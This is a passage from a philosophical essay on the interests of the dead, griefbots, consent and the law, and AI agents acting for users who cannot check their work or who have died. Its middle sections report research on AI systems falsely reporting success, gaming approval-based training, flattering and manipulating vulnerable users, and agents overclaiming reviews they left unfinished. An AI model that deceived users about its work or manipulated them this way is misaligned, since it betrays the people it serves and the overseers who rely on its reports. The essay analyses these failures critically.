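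A hedonist will not regret this omission, since the dead feel nothing that a study could measure. People who think events after death can harm the ante-mortem person need to know what that person wanted, which neither study tried to find out. The effects on survivors still matter if the dead person cared about them. Ruth wanted above all for Sam to thrive, so a bot of her would help satisfy her strongest desire if it helped him, and help frustrate it if it kept him from living his own life. Manning, who lost his sister as a child, found it frightening to imagine himself at eleven with a chatbot that answered as her late at night.

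### What the dead could lose

Suppose Sam, at thirty, makes a bot from Ruth's letters, emails and home videos. The bot would say things she never said. Many would be harmless, like a story about a scarf, and she might not have minded them. It would be worse if the bot told Sam that Ruth had regretted having him, or if someone coaxed it into insulting her sister.

More data would not fully solve the problem. Kozlovski and colleagues argue that people often face choices in which their reasons and values don't favour any one option, and that they partly shape who they are by choosing. A bot also has to pick an option, but the person it imitates hasn't made that choice. If the bot uses its earlier answers as evidence of what that person was like, it may drift further from them with each conversation. So even a bot with a perfect record of Ruth could tell Sam only what she *might* have said about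 his divorce.

Some inaccuracies might be what the dead person wanted. The woman who left out her family's secrets probably respected her grandmother's wishes, though this made the bot less truthful. A strict father who was proud of it might object to a gentle version of himself, while another might be relieved that his daughter had forgotten his strictness. Whether such editing frustrates a desire depends on whether the person wanted people to know them as they were or to think well of them.

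The disclosure of private writing is a separate loss. Spitale and Germani suggest that someone might be happy for relatives to read her diary but not for an AI to use it to write new statements in her name. She might also object to a company having the diary, even if the bot never mentioned its contents. If Ruth had emailed a friend about an illness that she kept from her family, Sam's upload would frustrate her wish for secrecy as soon as he or a stranger read the email. Her friend, who may still be alive, could also object.

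Companies could also use the dead to sell things. Spitale and Germani imagine a firm that builds a bot of someone's grandfather without asking anyone and then offers it to the family for $9.99 a month. Following the bioethicist Craig Klugman, they compare this to an amusement park that photographs you on a ride and sells you the picture at the exit. A bot could also recommend products in conversation. This would wrong the grandson by exploiting his trust. Someone who believes in posthumous harm can add that it also wrongs the grandfather, if he would have hated to help a company take money from his family.

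### Whether a digital double can carry on a life

A griefbot might also give the dead something they wanted. Bommer chose to make his, and some people find it comforting to think that a bot will help others remember them. Iglesias and colleagues make a more ambitious argument about "digital doppelgängers", AI systems modelled closely on one person. In outline:

1. Much of what makes a longer life worth having is that our projects and relationships continue.
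2. An AI system modelled on a person could continue some of those projects and relationships after the person's death.
3. So it could secure some of the benefits of a longer life, even if it is not literally that person living on.

The conclusion is modest because it doesn't require the doppelgänger to *be* the person. Kozlovski and colleagues mention a stronger proposal by Karpus and Strasser, which draws on Parfit's idea that what matters in survival is psychological connection, such as shared memories and intentions. This connection comes in degrees. On their account, some bots may count as an extension of a person, and for others there may be no definite answer. A bot made from one woman's emails has a record of a few of her memories at most, so its connection to her would be slight.

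The second step is true of only some desires. Ruth wanted to bring Sam up herself, and a bot reading to him every night in her voice would not have satisfied this desire, for the reason Feinberg gave about the author whose book someone else writes. But if she wanted Sam to hear how his grandparents met, a bot could satisfy that wish without being her. A recording would satisfy it just as well and couldn't get the story wrong, so the desires a griefbot can most clearly satisfy give little reason to let it invent anything.

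Wanting a cause to succeed is a better example of a preference that can be satisfied after death. The parents of Joaquin Oliver, a student killed in the 2018 shooting at a school in Parkland, Florida, made an AI version of him, and the journalist Jim Acosta interviewed it in 2025 as part of their campaign for gun control. If the victim of a shooting had cared about gun control, a campaign that succeeded partly because of his avatar would satisfy his desire. If he had never thought about it, the campaign might still be good, but its success would satisfy his parents' desire rather than his.

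A relationship also needs another person, and Bommer's wife wasn't sure she would use his bot after his death. If he wanted her to be able to hear his voice, the bot satisfied his desire as soon as it worked. If he wanted her to keep talking with him, satisfying his desire depended on her, and she had no duty to do it.

### Consent when the person left no instructions

Tomasz Hollanek and Katarzyna Nowaczyk-Basińska proposed in 2024 that a griefbot should require mutual consent from the person whose data goes into it (the donor) and the person who talks to it (the interactant). This rule protects Bommer's wife as well as Bommer. According to Spitale and Germani, Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska want the donor to consent explicitly while alive, or at least the next of kin to give permission.

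The mutual consent rule works less well for Ruth, who died more than twenty years ago and could not have agreed to something she had never heard of. If the rule requires the donor's own consent, nobody may make a bot of her, or of almost anyone else who died before these products existed. If her next of kin can consent for her, that person is Sam, who also wants to talk to the bot. He would then be consenting for both sides, with nobody else to speak for Ruth.

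In 2023, Edina Harbinja and colleagues suggested the opposite default, under which relatives may make a chatbot of a dead person unless that person left an enforceable "do not bot me" clause. This respects people who plan ahead, but most people don't, and Ruth's silence is not evidence that she would have been willing.

Permission might be a bad default even if most people would approve. Suppose, with invented numbers, that seven in ten people would like their family to have a bot of them, with a strength of 2, and three in ten would hate it, with a strength of 8. If none of them leave instructions and relatives make a bot of each, the average value to the dead is 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 8 = −1. Nobody has measured how strongly people feel about this. The calculation also covers only people who had a wish about chatbots and didn't record it. Ruth probably had no such wish, only broader ones about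 privacy, her reputation and Sam.

Shi and DiFranzo think that asking for consent once is not enough, because the system changes afterwards. A company may replace the model, a relative may take over the account, or a private bot may become public. They propose "relational authority", under which several people share the right to make decisions about a bot and records must show who holds that right at each stage. Every bot would carry a note of who made it and from what, and would label each reply as a recording, a retrieved passage or an invention. Anyone with a plausible claim, such as a sibling who appears in the photographs, could ask for a review but would not have an automatic veto.

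Under this approach, Ruth's bot would carry the label "made by her son from letters and videos". If it revealed a family secret, her brother could complain, and the company might remove the letter containing the secret and keep the rest. That is better than asking Sam for permission twice. But it depends on a living person noticing and caring, so a woman with one devoted son and no other relatives would have nobody to object for her.

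When someone has left no instructions, it makes sense for the default to depend on what the bot does. Few mothers would mind an adult son searching through their home videos, and many would be pleased, so silence can reasonably count as permission. Inventing new remarks in her voice for him alone is more doubtful. He should at least be able to see which words are hers, and the bot should sometimes say that she left no answer. For public or commercial use, silence should count as refusal, since people who would hate it have a lot to lose and those who would like it can easily say so. Someone who thinks the dead have no interests can accept most of this for the sake of Sam and the rest of Ruth's family.

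### Whom the law protects

The GDPR, the European Union's main data-protection law, does not cover dead people's data and lets each member country decide whether to protect it. Under the GDPR, a company that trains a model on Ruth's emails has duties only to the living people who wrote to her or whom she mentioned. France lets people leave directions about their data, and Italy lets heirs exercise some of a dead person's data rights. Kozlovski and colleagues report that Britain has no statute protecting such data, which leaves only contracts. The European Court of Human Rights has accepted that an attack on a dead person's memory can violate the privacy of their living relatives.

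American law on replicas began with celebrities. Under California's civil code, if a person's name or likeness had commercial value, their heirs control its use for seventy years after death. Since 2025 this has included digital replicas in films and sound recordings. New York requires consent for certain replicas of performers for forty years after they die. Neither law would help Ruth, who was not famous. Both treat a likeness as property, so an heir can license a performance that the dead actor would have refused.

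In 2025 the Danish government proposed a broader rule that would let anyone object when others publicly shared realistic digital imitations of their face, voice or body without consent. As drafted, the protection would last for fifty years after death. It would have protected someone like Qiao Renliang even if he had never been famous, but it would not have applied to a bot that Sam kept to himself.

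Laws about accounts mostly determine who may read a dead person's messages. In most American states, if the owner used the platform's own tool to choose who may see the account, that choice overrides the will. Without the owner's consent, an executor can normally get a list of the messages but cannot read them. In 2018, Germany's highest civil court instead gave a dead girl's parents access to her Facebook account, because her contract had passed to them with the rest of her estate. Neither approach covers what relatives may make from messages they already have, and Barbeau needed nobody's permission to use texts on his own phone.

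Newer rules on chatbots concern the user. California and New York regulate companion chatbots, which simulate a relationship with the user. The EU's AI Act requires chatbots to disclose that they are AI, and bans systems that cause significant harm by exploiting people's vulnerabilities. Kozlovski and colleagues write that it is unclear whether bereavement counts as such a vulnerability.

| Rule | Whom it mainly protects | Would it affect a private bot of Ruth? |
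|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Living people whose data is in her messages | Only through them |
| French directions about data | Dead people who left directions | Only if she had left some |
| California and New York replica laws | Heirs of public figures | No |
| Danish proposal of 2025 | Everyone, for fifty years after death | No, unless Sam shared it |
| American account laws | The account holder's secrets | Only messages Sam did not already have |
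| Companion-chatbot laws and the AI Act | The living user | Yes, by protecting Sam |

If Ruth were alive today and lived in England, she could put a "do not bot me" clause in her will. It would probably have only moral force, like instructions for her burial. She might do better to leave Sam her house on condition that he never made a bot of her, since courts often enforce clear conditions on gifts. But this would bind only people who inherited from her. Sam could also lose his home, and she cared far more about him than about what a chatbot might say in her name.

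## An AI system whose user will never see the result

A condition in Ruth's will would do little good if nobody could check whether Sam kept to it. Living people face the same problem when they give work to an AI system and cannot inspect the result. Suppose Nora gives an AI system a budget and asks it to restore a wetland on another continent by hiring people to block the drainage ditches and replant the reeds. She will never go there, and she will hear about it only from the system. Her desire for the restoration has a strength of 10, and believing that it has happened would give her pleasure worth 3. The system has three options:

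- (A) restore the wetland and truthfully report success;
- (B) do nothing and report success;
- (C) restore the wetland and send no report.

### What each option is worth to Nora

| Option | Mental-state theory | Unrestricted desire-satisfaction theory | Theory requiring awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: restore and report | 3 | 10 | 10 |
| B: do nothing and report success | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| C: restore and stay silent | 0 | 10 | 0 |

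An unsatisfied desire counts as zero here. If it counted as −10, as in Ann's case, only B's score on the unrestricted theory would change, falling to −10.

On a mental-state theory, only the report affects Nora's welfare, so A and B are equally good for her. If restoring the wetland has any downside for her, B is better. If the system could secretly spend the unused budget on music that gave her pleasure worth 2, B would score 5.

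The unrestricted theory makes A and C equal, because the report doesn't affect the wetland. If sending it had any downside, a system guided only by this score would choose C. But most people also want to feel pleased, and a wish for that pleasure of strength 3 would change the scores to 13, 3 and 10. A pluralist who counts both pleasure and satisfied desires would reach the same totals.

*Concurrent Awareness Desire Satisfactionism* defends the theory that requires awareness. On that theory, only A has any value, because B leaves the desire unsatisfied and C leaves Nora unaware that it is satisfied.

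Nora may want the wetland for the herons' sake rather than her own. Barrett draws this distinction in *A Simple Solution to the Scope Problem*. The last two columns are based on the assumption that her desire counts towards her welfare either way.

### A lie she never discovers

Option B is like Nozick's experience machine for a single belief. One might object that Nora also wants the system not to deceive her. If that desire has a strength of 4, the unrestricted theory gives A and C 14 each and still gives B 0. The theory requiring awareness also gives A 14, provided she knows that the report is honest. The mental-state scores for A, B and C stay at 3, 3 and 0, because she never finds out about the lie. The objection therefore strengthens the case against B only on theories that already gave it 0.

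A hedonist could point to the risk of discovery, though that risk is also a reason to lie more carefully. If there is a one in ten chance that a stray photograph will expose the lie, and discovering it would lower Nora's well-being by 20, B is worth 3 − 0.1 × 20 = 1.

A better answer is that a theory of well-being doesn't settle what the system should do. Hedonists such as Crisp can still hold that lying to Nora is wrong even if it doesn't make her worse off. A duty of honesty would rule out B whichever theory of well-being is true. The system could then give Nora the pleasure only by doing the work, so a hedonist would also choose A.

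However, a rule against lying doesn't forbid silence. Suppose the system restores the wetland and truthfully reports this in May, but a dam fails in August and the wetland dries out. For a hedonist, Nora is better off if the system says nothing and leaves the dam broken. On the unrestricted theory, she is better off if the system repairs it, whether or not she hears about it. A duty of honesty would avoid the hedonist's result only if it required telling her bad news she hasn't asked for.

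### What a user's approval can measure

A common training method pushes AI assistants toward following the mental-state column, though developers don't intend this. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, and a separate model learns from their choices to score responses. Training then makes the assistant more likely to produce high-scoring responses. If Nora gives her rating after reading the report, she will rate A and B the same, and under C she has nothing to rate.

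Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analysed what RLHF learns when evaluators see only part of what a system did. The true value of a course of events s is G(s). Evaluators see only an observation O(s), and B(s′ | O(s)) is how likely they then think it is that s′ happened. The score that RLHF learns is, apart from a constant:

G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | O(s)) × G(s′), summed over every s′ that might have happened

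Suppose Nora thinks that nine in ten success reports are true. She then rates every success report 0.9 × 10 = 9, whether or not the wetland exists. A system that fails one time in five and admits it averages 0.8 × 9 = 7.2. A system that always reports success averages 9, even if it never blocks a ditch, so training on her ratings favours lying.

Lang and colleagues prove that if the behaviour that looks best to evaluators is not the best, it must have at least one of two faults relative to the best behaviour. One is deceptive inflation, which makes evaluators overestimate the results more. In their example, an assistant installing software hides the error messages, and an evaluator who isn't suspicious enough prefers the clean log. The other is overjustification, which makes evaluators underestimate the results less but makes the results themselves worse. Suppose the budget could restore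 ten hectares, each worth 1 to Nora, but she gives a plain report only a 70% chance of being true. Restoring all ten and sending a plain report then scores 7, while restoring eight and spending the rest on a film that removes all her doubts scores 8.

The theorem assumes that what evaluators see depends only on the state of the world. Lang and colleagues deliberately left out systems that report their own results to people, such as one that falsely tells you your investments are growing. Their proof would apply if Nora watched the site through a webcam that the system could point at the only wet corner. It does not strictly cover option B, although her ratings would be misleading for the same reason.

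The theorem suggests that training should account for what the evaluator cannot see. In four small simulated tests, ordinary RLHF never found the best behaviour, while a version that accounted for the evaluator's limited view found it in three. But this version had to know exactly what the evaluator would believe after each observation. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) tries to relax that requirement. It cites an earlier experiment in which people watching a video rewarded a robot hand for grasping a ball when the hand was only in front of it.

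Even a system that knows exactly what the evaluator believes may be unable to infer her preferences from her ratings. When two outcomes look the same to her, her ratings reveal only their average value to her, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. No number of ratings could show that Nora prefers a real wetland to a false report of one. Her original request shows this clearly, so the system should treat it as better evidence of what she wants than how pleased she was afterwards.

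### Flattery and long-term satisfaction

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the new version within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model had become noticeably more sycophantic, meaning too eager to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Among other changes, the update added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its main training signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

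The users who tried the new version before launch seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that it felt slightly off, but OpenAI trusted the users' response and launched it, a decision the company later called "the wrong call". OpenAI described its diagnosis as an early assessment, so it is uncertain how much the ratings contributed. The case also differs from Nora's because users could read everything the model wrote, although they could not see what its advice would do to them later.

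In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the problem, OpenAI said it would change how it uses feedback to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help people who follow bad advice and regret it, but not Nora, who would be as satisfied with B as with A ten years later. *RLHS* (2025) similarly argues that training should consider what people gain after a conversation ends. For Nora, this would work only if someone showed the rater the wetland itself.

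Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explain how a small bias in ratings can grow. In an idealised version of the training, the new probability of each response is proportional to:

original probability × e^(β × score)

β measures how hard the training pushes towards high scores. The formula applies to any behaviour, so it can also describe how a system reports a failed restoration. Suppose the system claims success after 2% of failures before this training, and raters score the false claim 1 point higher than an honest admission. If β is 3, the share of false claims rises to (0.02 × e³) ÷ (0.02 × e³ + 0.98) ≈ 29%. If β is 6, it rises to 89%.

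Their experiments used questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. On roughly 30–40% of them, publicly available scoring models gave higher average scores to responses that agreed with the user than to responses that corrected the mistake. Selecting the highest-scoring of several responses made agreement more common on those questions and less common on questions where the corrections scored higher. So approval can also teach a system to be truthful, if the people giving it recognise the truth and prefer to hear it. Nora might well prefer the truth, but she can't recognise it.

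Other experiments suggest that the problem goes beyond flattery. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024), language models trained on feedback from simulated users reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. When only 2% of users were vulnerable to such tactics, the models learned to target them and behaved properly with everyone else. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that RLHF made a small open model, Llama-3-8b, more prone to overly optimistic claims. It increased deception more when the truth was unknown than when it was known to be unfavourable. A similar system might be most likely to reassure Nora when nobody had checked whether the reeds survived.

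### Reports of work that nobody did

Some AI agents already do something like option B, though usually after doing part of the work. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on reviewing sets of files, for example to look for security problems in a billing service. Every set was small enough for each model to read in full. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file untouched, even though seeing one distinctive line counted as touching a file. In 80.4% of these incomplete reviews, the agent either claimed to have read everything or did not disclose the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted faults about 1.8 times as often as agents that had touched every file.

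The models misled people in different ways. In 100 runs, Claude Opus 5 falsely claimed a complete review 36 times, and it never left the gap undisclosed without also making a false claim. Grok-4.6 made 8 false claims but left the gap undisclosed 54 times. A rule that forbids only lying would catch most of Claude's misleading reports and few of Grok's.

These results also matter for the theory requiring awareness. Agents touched every file in 366 runs and falsely claimed a complete review in 409. Even if agents claimed completeness in all 366 successful runs, only 366 ÷ (366 + 409) ≈ 47% of those claims would be true. If reports about wetlands were no more reliable, Nora's belief in a true report would be correct only by luck, which falls short of awareness. Option A would then be worth 0 to her because false reports were so common, even though the system had done the work and told the truth.

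Another AI model may not be able to check the work for her reliably. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) found that AI judges are easily fooled. In one set of tasks, they took a confident closing message as evidence of success. In another, they took a long series of actions as evidence, and the best judge scored 0.54 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing. A check would have to look at the wetland, for example through satellite images that the system cannot alter.

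None of this proves that training on approval causes false reports. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) found that agents report a failure honestly when something tells them that their tool has failed. They mostly make up results when they would have to infer the failure themselves, which looks more like careless guessing than an attempt to please. According to *Failure-Transparent Agents* (2026), agents made far fewer unsupported claims when a policy required them to report their evidence in a structured way. Nora could therefore ask for dated photographs and the contractors' invoices instead of a message saying that all is well. *Empty Commitments* (2026) tested four open models without tools. They claimed to have done something that never happened, such as setting a reminder, in 8.7% of responses, but in 41.2% they said that they could not do it.

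### Whether AI should aim to satisfy preferences

A system that chooses B fails to satisfy Nora's preference, because she wanted a wetland, not a pleasing message. Someone who thinks AI should satisfy people's preferences can therefore accept all these criticisms of training on approval. But in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues argue that satisfying preferences is the wrong aim for a general-purpose assistant, even one that could measure them well.

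One of their reasons is that "preference" can mean several things. A rating records someone's answer to a particular question. That answer may differ from what is best for her, and from what she thinks best after considering everyone affected. For example, most users might say they would enjoy a model that writes copyrighted stories, even though some of them think it shouldn't. Nora's approval, her comfort and her belief that the wetland ought to exist are also distinct, and she could have one without the others. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) traces the habit of using preferences in place of values to the economic theory of revealed preference, which infers what people want from what they choose.

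Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue that preferences are not basic. People form them from their values and reasons, revise them as they learn, and sometimes adapt them to addictive or oppressive circumstances. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) adds that if we judge a system only by whether it satisfies the preferences people express, we cannot tell whether it respects people or has shaped what they want. Suppose the system talks Nora into wanting the land to stay dry, with a strength of 10. If she knows that it is dry, this outcome scores as highly as A under the theory that requires awareness, because she no longer has the old desire. The unrestricted theory also counts her old desire, so if frustrating that desire is worth −10, the total is 10 − 10 = 0. Luper's rule about desires that people abandon voluntarily would also give 0 if the system had manipulated her, but not if it had persuaded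 her with good reasons.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want general-purpose assistants to meet the standards of a good assistant rather than match preferences. Society would have to work out those standards. Such an assistant admits that it is uncertain what a user wants, respects her values and leaves hard choices to her. It does not manipulate her, and it may refuse to harm others. It would restore the wetland because Nora asked it to and it agreed, without needing to decide whether the wetland was good for her. If blocking the ditches would flood a neighbour's house, the assistant would raise the problem with Nora and might refuse.

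Defenders of preference satisfaction have several replies, some of which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues partly accept. They agree that learning a score from people's preferences can work for narrow tasks, such as buying groceries, where people are willing to trade one value against another. They also think that aiming at what people would want if they were better informed is a partial solution, though it doesn't tell an assistant what to do when someone's values really change. They point out that RLHF raters often judge whether a response is helpful, harmless or truthful, so existing training already teaches these standards, however its developers describe it. If so, their proposal may change current practice less than it seems to.

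A defender can also argue that if the standards of a good assistant come from what people would agree to, preferences still matter, but as preferences about how assistants should behave. Nora has a good reason to want an honest assistant. A report pleases her only because she trusts it, and if she knew the system would report success whatever happened, she would learn nothing from the report. Even a hedonist user should therefore prefer a system that doesn't choose B, at least if its users understand how it works.

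It is harder to say what the system should do if Nora asks it not to tell her about a failed restoration. A good assistant could respect that request, since she has chosen not to know and nobody is deceiving her. But if she hears nothing for a year, she will probably guess why. To keep her from guessing, the system would have to stay silent after a success too, which is option C.

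## An AI system still acting for someone who has died

Suppose Nora dies when the system has blocked half the ditches and spent half her money. Whether finishing the wetland would still be good for her depends on the theory of welfare, but no theory of welfare settles whether the system may keep spending her money. The law has a default rule about this for human agents.

### What death does to an agent's authority

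In law, an agent is someone who agrees to act on behalf of another person, the principal, and under that person's control. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), a summary of American case law that courts often follow, the principal's death ends the agent's authority only once the agent has notice of it. If a human agent paid Nora's contractor on Wednesday without knowing that she had died on Monday, the agent still had authority to pay. According to *Does the Agency Die When the Principal Becomes Mentally Incapacitated?*, the previous Restatement ended the authority at death even if nobody had told the agent, with some exceptions.

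A Michigan court held in *In re Capuzzi Estate* that a person's death does not revoke what their agent has already completed. After the agent learns of the death, the executor or administrator of the estate controls the dead person's assets, according to Keystone Law's *Does power of attorney end at death*.

One reason for the rule is that an agent needs someone to answer to. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) quotes the Restatement's commentary, which assumes that the principal can always assess the agent's work, give new instructions and revoke the authority. Nora can no longer do any of these things. But this can't be the whole reason, because a principal with severe dementia can't do them either, and the law lets people sign a power of attorney that continues after they lose capacity. A woman with dementia still owns her money, whereas a dead woman's money belongs to her heirs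 and creditors.

The main exception also protects the living. If Nora borrowed money from a friend and gave him the power to sell her boat if she didn't repay it, he can normally still use that power after she dies, because it exists for his benefit rather than hers.

A trustee, by contrast, receives property from the person who sets up the trust and must manage it under written terms. The trustee's duties never depended on that person's continuing control, so the death doesn't change them. Beneficiaries, or a regulator if the trust is charitable, can take a bad trustee to court. Nora could therefore have left money in trust for the wetland, within the legal limits on control by the dead.

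### Which model suits an AI system

Software doesn't fit either role neatly. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) observes that a human agent agrees to be under the principal's control, while software does not. If Nora's system is legally just a tool, like a standing order at a bank, it has no authority for her death to end, and it keeps running until somebody turns it off. *A Post-Mortem Protocol for AI Agents* warns that such a system would keep paying bills and sending the dead person's scheduled messages to the living, while the family couldn't get at what they needed.

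Two speculative designs from August 2026 propose opposite remedies. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026) deals with AI agents that run on a blockchain and belong to whoever holds a secret key. If the key is lost, the heirs may have a death certificate and a court order but nowhere to send them. One character complains, "My father is dead and his agent has not noticed." The design adds a registry of deaths that every compliant agent subscribes to, so that each agent passes to a new owner without ever being ownerless.

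*Afterlife Delegation Protocol* (2026) describes an arrangement closer to a trust. A person writes a will for an AI agent and tests it by talking to the agent in a simulation set after their death. Once witnesses confirm the death, the will can no longer be changed and the money passes to the agent, which can pay suppliers only on proof of delivery. The agent may move to newer AI models, but the will still binds it, and only a procedure the person agreed to in advance can shut it down.

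Inheritance puts a living person in charge, but Nora's heir could sell the site and spend the money on something else. The delegation design protects her wish better but makes mistakes harder to correct. If the will requires every ditch to be blocked and one ditch turns out to keep a village dry, nobody may have the power to change the instruction. Nora's system also needs an inspector even more than a human trustee would, because software has no reputation or savings to lose and AI agents often claim to have finished work they haven't done.

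A sensible default is for the system to stop making new commitments when it learns of the death, make any unfinished work safe, and give its records to the executor. It should carry on only if Nora said so in writing and named a living person who can inspect, correct and stop it. In practice, that person would be a trustee who uses the system as a tool. Nora then runs the risk that the trustee is lazy, as anyone who sets up a trust does.

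The notice rule needs changing for software, because a system that never checks whether its user is alive might never get notice of the death. But treating silence as death would be dangerous. If Nora were on a six-week trek without a phone, she would still want her rent paid. After a long silence, the system could pause new projects, keep paying the essential bills and contact somebody she had named.

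### Sorting Nora's instructions

Even someone with authority to act has to know which of Nora's instructions still express something she wanted. Her death cancels any desire she had only on condition that she was alive. It frustrates any that required her presence, and the rest can still be satisfied.

| Instruction | What death does to the wish behind it | What the system should do |
|---|---|---|
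| Order groceries every Friday | Cancels it | Stop |
| Look for a cheaper flat for her | Cancels it | Stop |
| Send a friend birthday greetings each year | Frustrates it, if she wanted to keep in touch | Stop |
| Pay her brother's rent | Leaves it open, if she wanted him housed | Tell the executor, who may or may not have money for it |
| Restore the wetland | Leaves it open | Continue only under written terms |
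| Find the cat a home if she dies | Brings it into effect | Pass it to the executor at once |
| Keep her medical letters private | Leaves it open | Go on keeping them private |

Nora's wish for a restored wetland outlives the system's authority to spend money on it. The system needs no authority to keep her letters private, because it only has to avoid sharing them. However, the law may give an executor access to some of them.

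An AI system can stop ordering Nora's groceries when she dies because she no longer needs them. Her brother's rent is harder, since she may have meant to pay it for as long as he needed it or only for as long as she had a salary. The system could settle most of these cases by asking her, when she gives an instruction, "Should this continue if you die?"

### Oesterheld's sum over everyone who ever exists

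A system that serves millions of people also has to weigh their wishes against one another, so its designers must decide whether the dead count. Oesterheld (2015), in *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models*, gives an exact rule, and under it they do. Preference utilitarianism is the view that we should bring about whatever best satisfies everyone's preferences, added together. Oesterheld wanted a definition that could in theory serve as a specification for an AI system, and that didn't assume in advance who the agents are or what they want. It works like this:

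1. The world is a cellular automaton, a collection of cells that each have one of a limited number of states. A fixed rule turns each state of the world into the next. The full sequence of states is a history, h.
2. Any pattern on a finite group of cells is a structure. A person in such a world would be a structure, but so would a stone. The label str@i means that structure str exists at time step i.
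3. A utility function u gives every possible history a score. To judge whether a structure wants what u measures, imagine that somebody chose the structure in order to make u as high as possible, and apply Bayes' theorem: P(u | str@i) = P(str@i | u) × P(u) ÷ P(str@i). Simpler goals start out more probable.
4. The welfare of the structure is the average of the scores, weighted by these probabilities: U = Σ P(u | str@i) × u(h), summed over every u.
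5. The value of the history is the sum of U over all structures at all time steps.

Suppose the structure is Nora at one moment of her life, and she has one of two possible goals, a restored wetland or good news about one. Each starts with a probability of 0.5. Someone who wanted the wetland would have a 0.08 probability of choosing a structure that behaves like Nora, and someone who wanted good news would have a 0.02 probability. The probability that she wants the wetland is then 0.04 ÷ (0.04 + 0.01) = 0.8. If the system finishes the work after her death, the history scores 10 on the first goal and 0 on the second, so her welfare at that moment is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8.

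Nora's death doesn't remove this 8. Step 5 covers every time step, including those when she was alive, and u scores the whole history, including what happens after she dies. Oesterheld describes the total as covering "all agents ever coming into existence". In a footnote, he considers scoring only the part of history that begins when the structure exists, which would leave out what happened before Nora's time but still count what happens after her death.

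The result follows from adding up over time and from letting a person's welfare depend on events they never experience, though he doesn't argue that the dead can benefit. A hedonist would reject the second assumption at step 4. The sum also counts a person again at every time step, so it gives more weight to wishes held for longer, which is as awkward here as it was in Ruth's case.

Oesterheld acknowledges that nobody can compute the sum, even in a simulated world, and that in the real world it would require knowing the position of every particle. The sum also assumes that we can compare the strength of different people's preferences, and he warns that trivial structures with trivial preferences might dominate the total. The formula is useful for showing what a simple sum implies, but no system could operate by calculating it.

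### How many dead there are

The Population Reference Bureau estimates in *How Many People Have Ever Lived on Earth?* that about 117 billion people had been born by 2022, of whom 7.96 billion were alive. That leaves about 109 billion dead, or nearly 14 for every living person. If everyone counts equally, and a change would frustrate the wishes of just one in ten of the dead, those 10.9 billion people would outweigh the living even if every living person wanted the change just as strongly.

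The ratio of dead to living people is uncertain because nobody counted births for most of human history. Scientific American's *How Many People Have Ever Lived on Earth?* estimates slightly more than 93 billion births, or about ten dead for each living person. Random Lives' *How many people have ever lived?* (2026) estimates 66 billion, with a range of 54 to 83 billion. That is about seven dead for each living person, or nine at the top of the range. Most of the difference between the estimates comes from life expectancy. PRB assumes that it was about 10 years for most of history, while Random Lives uses 24 for farming societies and could find no lasting population with a life expectancy as low as PRB's. This is a good reason to prefer the lower total, though its Stone Age figures are mostly guesswork.

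"More than ten to one" is therefore right on PRB's figures and doubtful on others, but the dead are a large majority in all of them. Perhaps half of all children used to die before they were five, and few who did could have had wishes about the distant future. If half the dead are left out of the Random Lives estimate, the rest still outnumber the living by more than three to one.

The number of dead people overstates their influence, however, because most of their wishes are settled. A mother in 1348 who wanted her children to survive the plague got her wish or didn't, and either way it counts equally in every future a system could choose today. Only wishes that can still be fulfilled or thwarted can affect the choice. There may still be very many of these, since most people in medieval Europe presumably wanted their descendants to remain Christian.

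### Why Yudkowsky starts with the living

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that a very powerful AI system should act on the wishes that humanity would share if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be. He based this on the wishes of "those billions now in existence". When a reader asked whether the data would include historical humans, he explained how a system might model individual minds but didn't say whose.

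He did ask whether the past should have a veto over the future. He was discussing whether programmers should inspect the outcome before letting the system act, and he imagined showing America in 2000 to people from 1800. He thought even most abolitionists would have recoiled from marriages between black and white people. The example is a stronger argument against giving the dead a majority, because a majority could choose outcomes as well as block them.

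His later account, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, discusses whether to include the dead. It concedes that some of them contributed to the project of building AI and that their wishes would be less alien than those of animals. But it favors the boundary "people who are still alive" because it is simple and includes everyone now able to object, so people might settle on it without a fight. If it would be fair to include the physicist Leo Szilard, who died in 1964, the living can decide to include him, and he "won't rise from the grave and rebuke us" in the meantime.

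The same account includes young children, isolated tribes and any cryonics patients whom doctors could one day revive, partly because they will live in the resulting future, although none of them can object either. The distinction is reasonable, but it assumes that only people who will experience the future have a stake in it, which defenders of posthumous interests deny. A commenter on the page also doubts that the boundary is obvious, since others could just as well propose giving equal weight to everyone who has ever lived.

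A better argument for the boundary is that excluding the dead is easier to reverse than including them. The living can later vote to include the dead, but if the system starts with everyone and the dead hold most of the votes, the living may never be able to vote them out. Yudkowsky uses similar reasoning to defend starting with a collective decision instead of giving each person a separate one.

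### What each way of avoiding a dead majority gives up

Ignoring the preferences of the dead creates a problem even for people who don't want the dead to outvote them. If Nora's wish stops counting when she dies, a system with an expensive request from a ninety-five-year-old woman does best by waiting for her to die. The alternatives also have drawbacks.

| What the system counts | What it gives up |
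|---|---|
| Only the wishes of people alive now | Nora's wetland, unless a living person cares about it |
| Only wishes about one's own life | The wish that a distant coast stay clean, even for the living |
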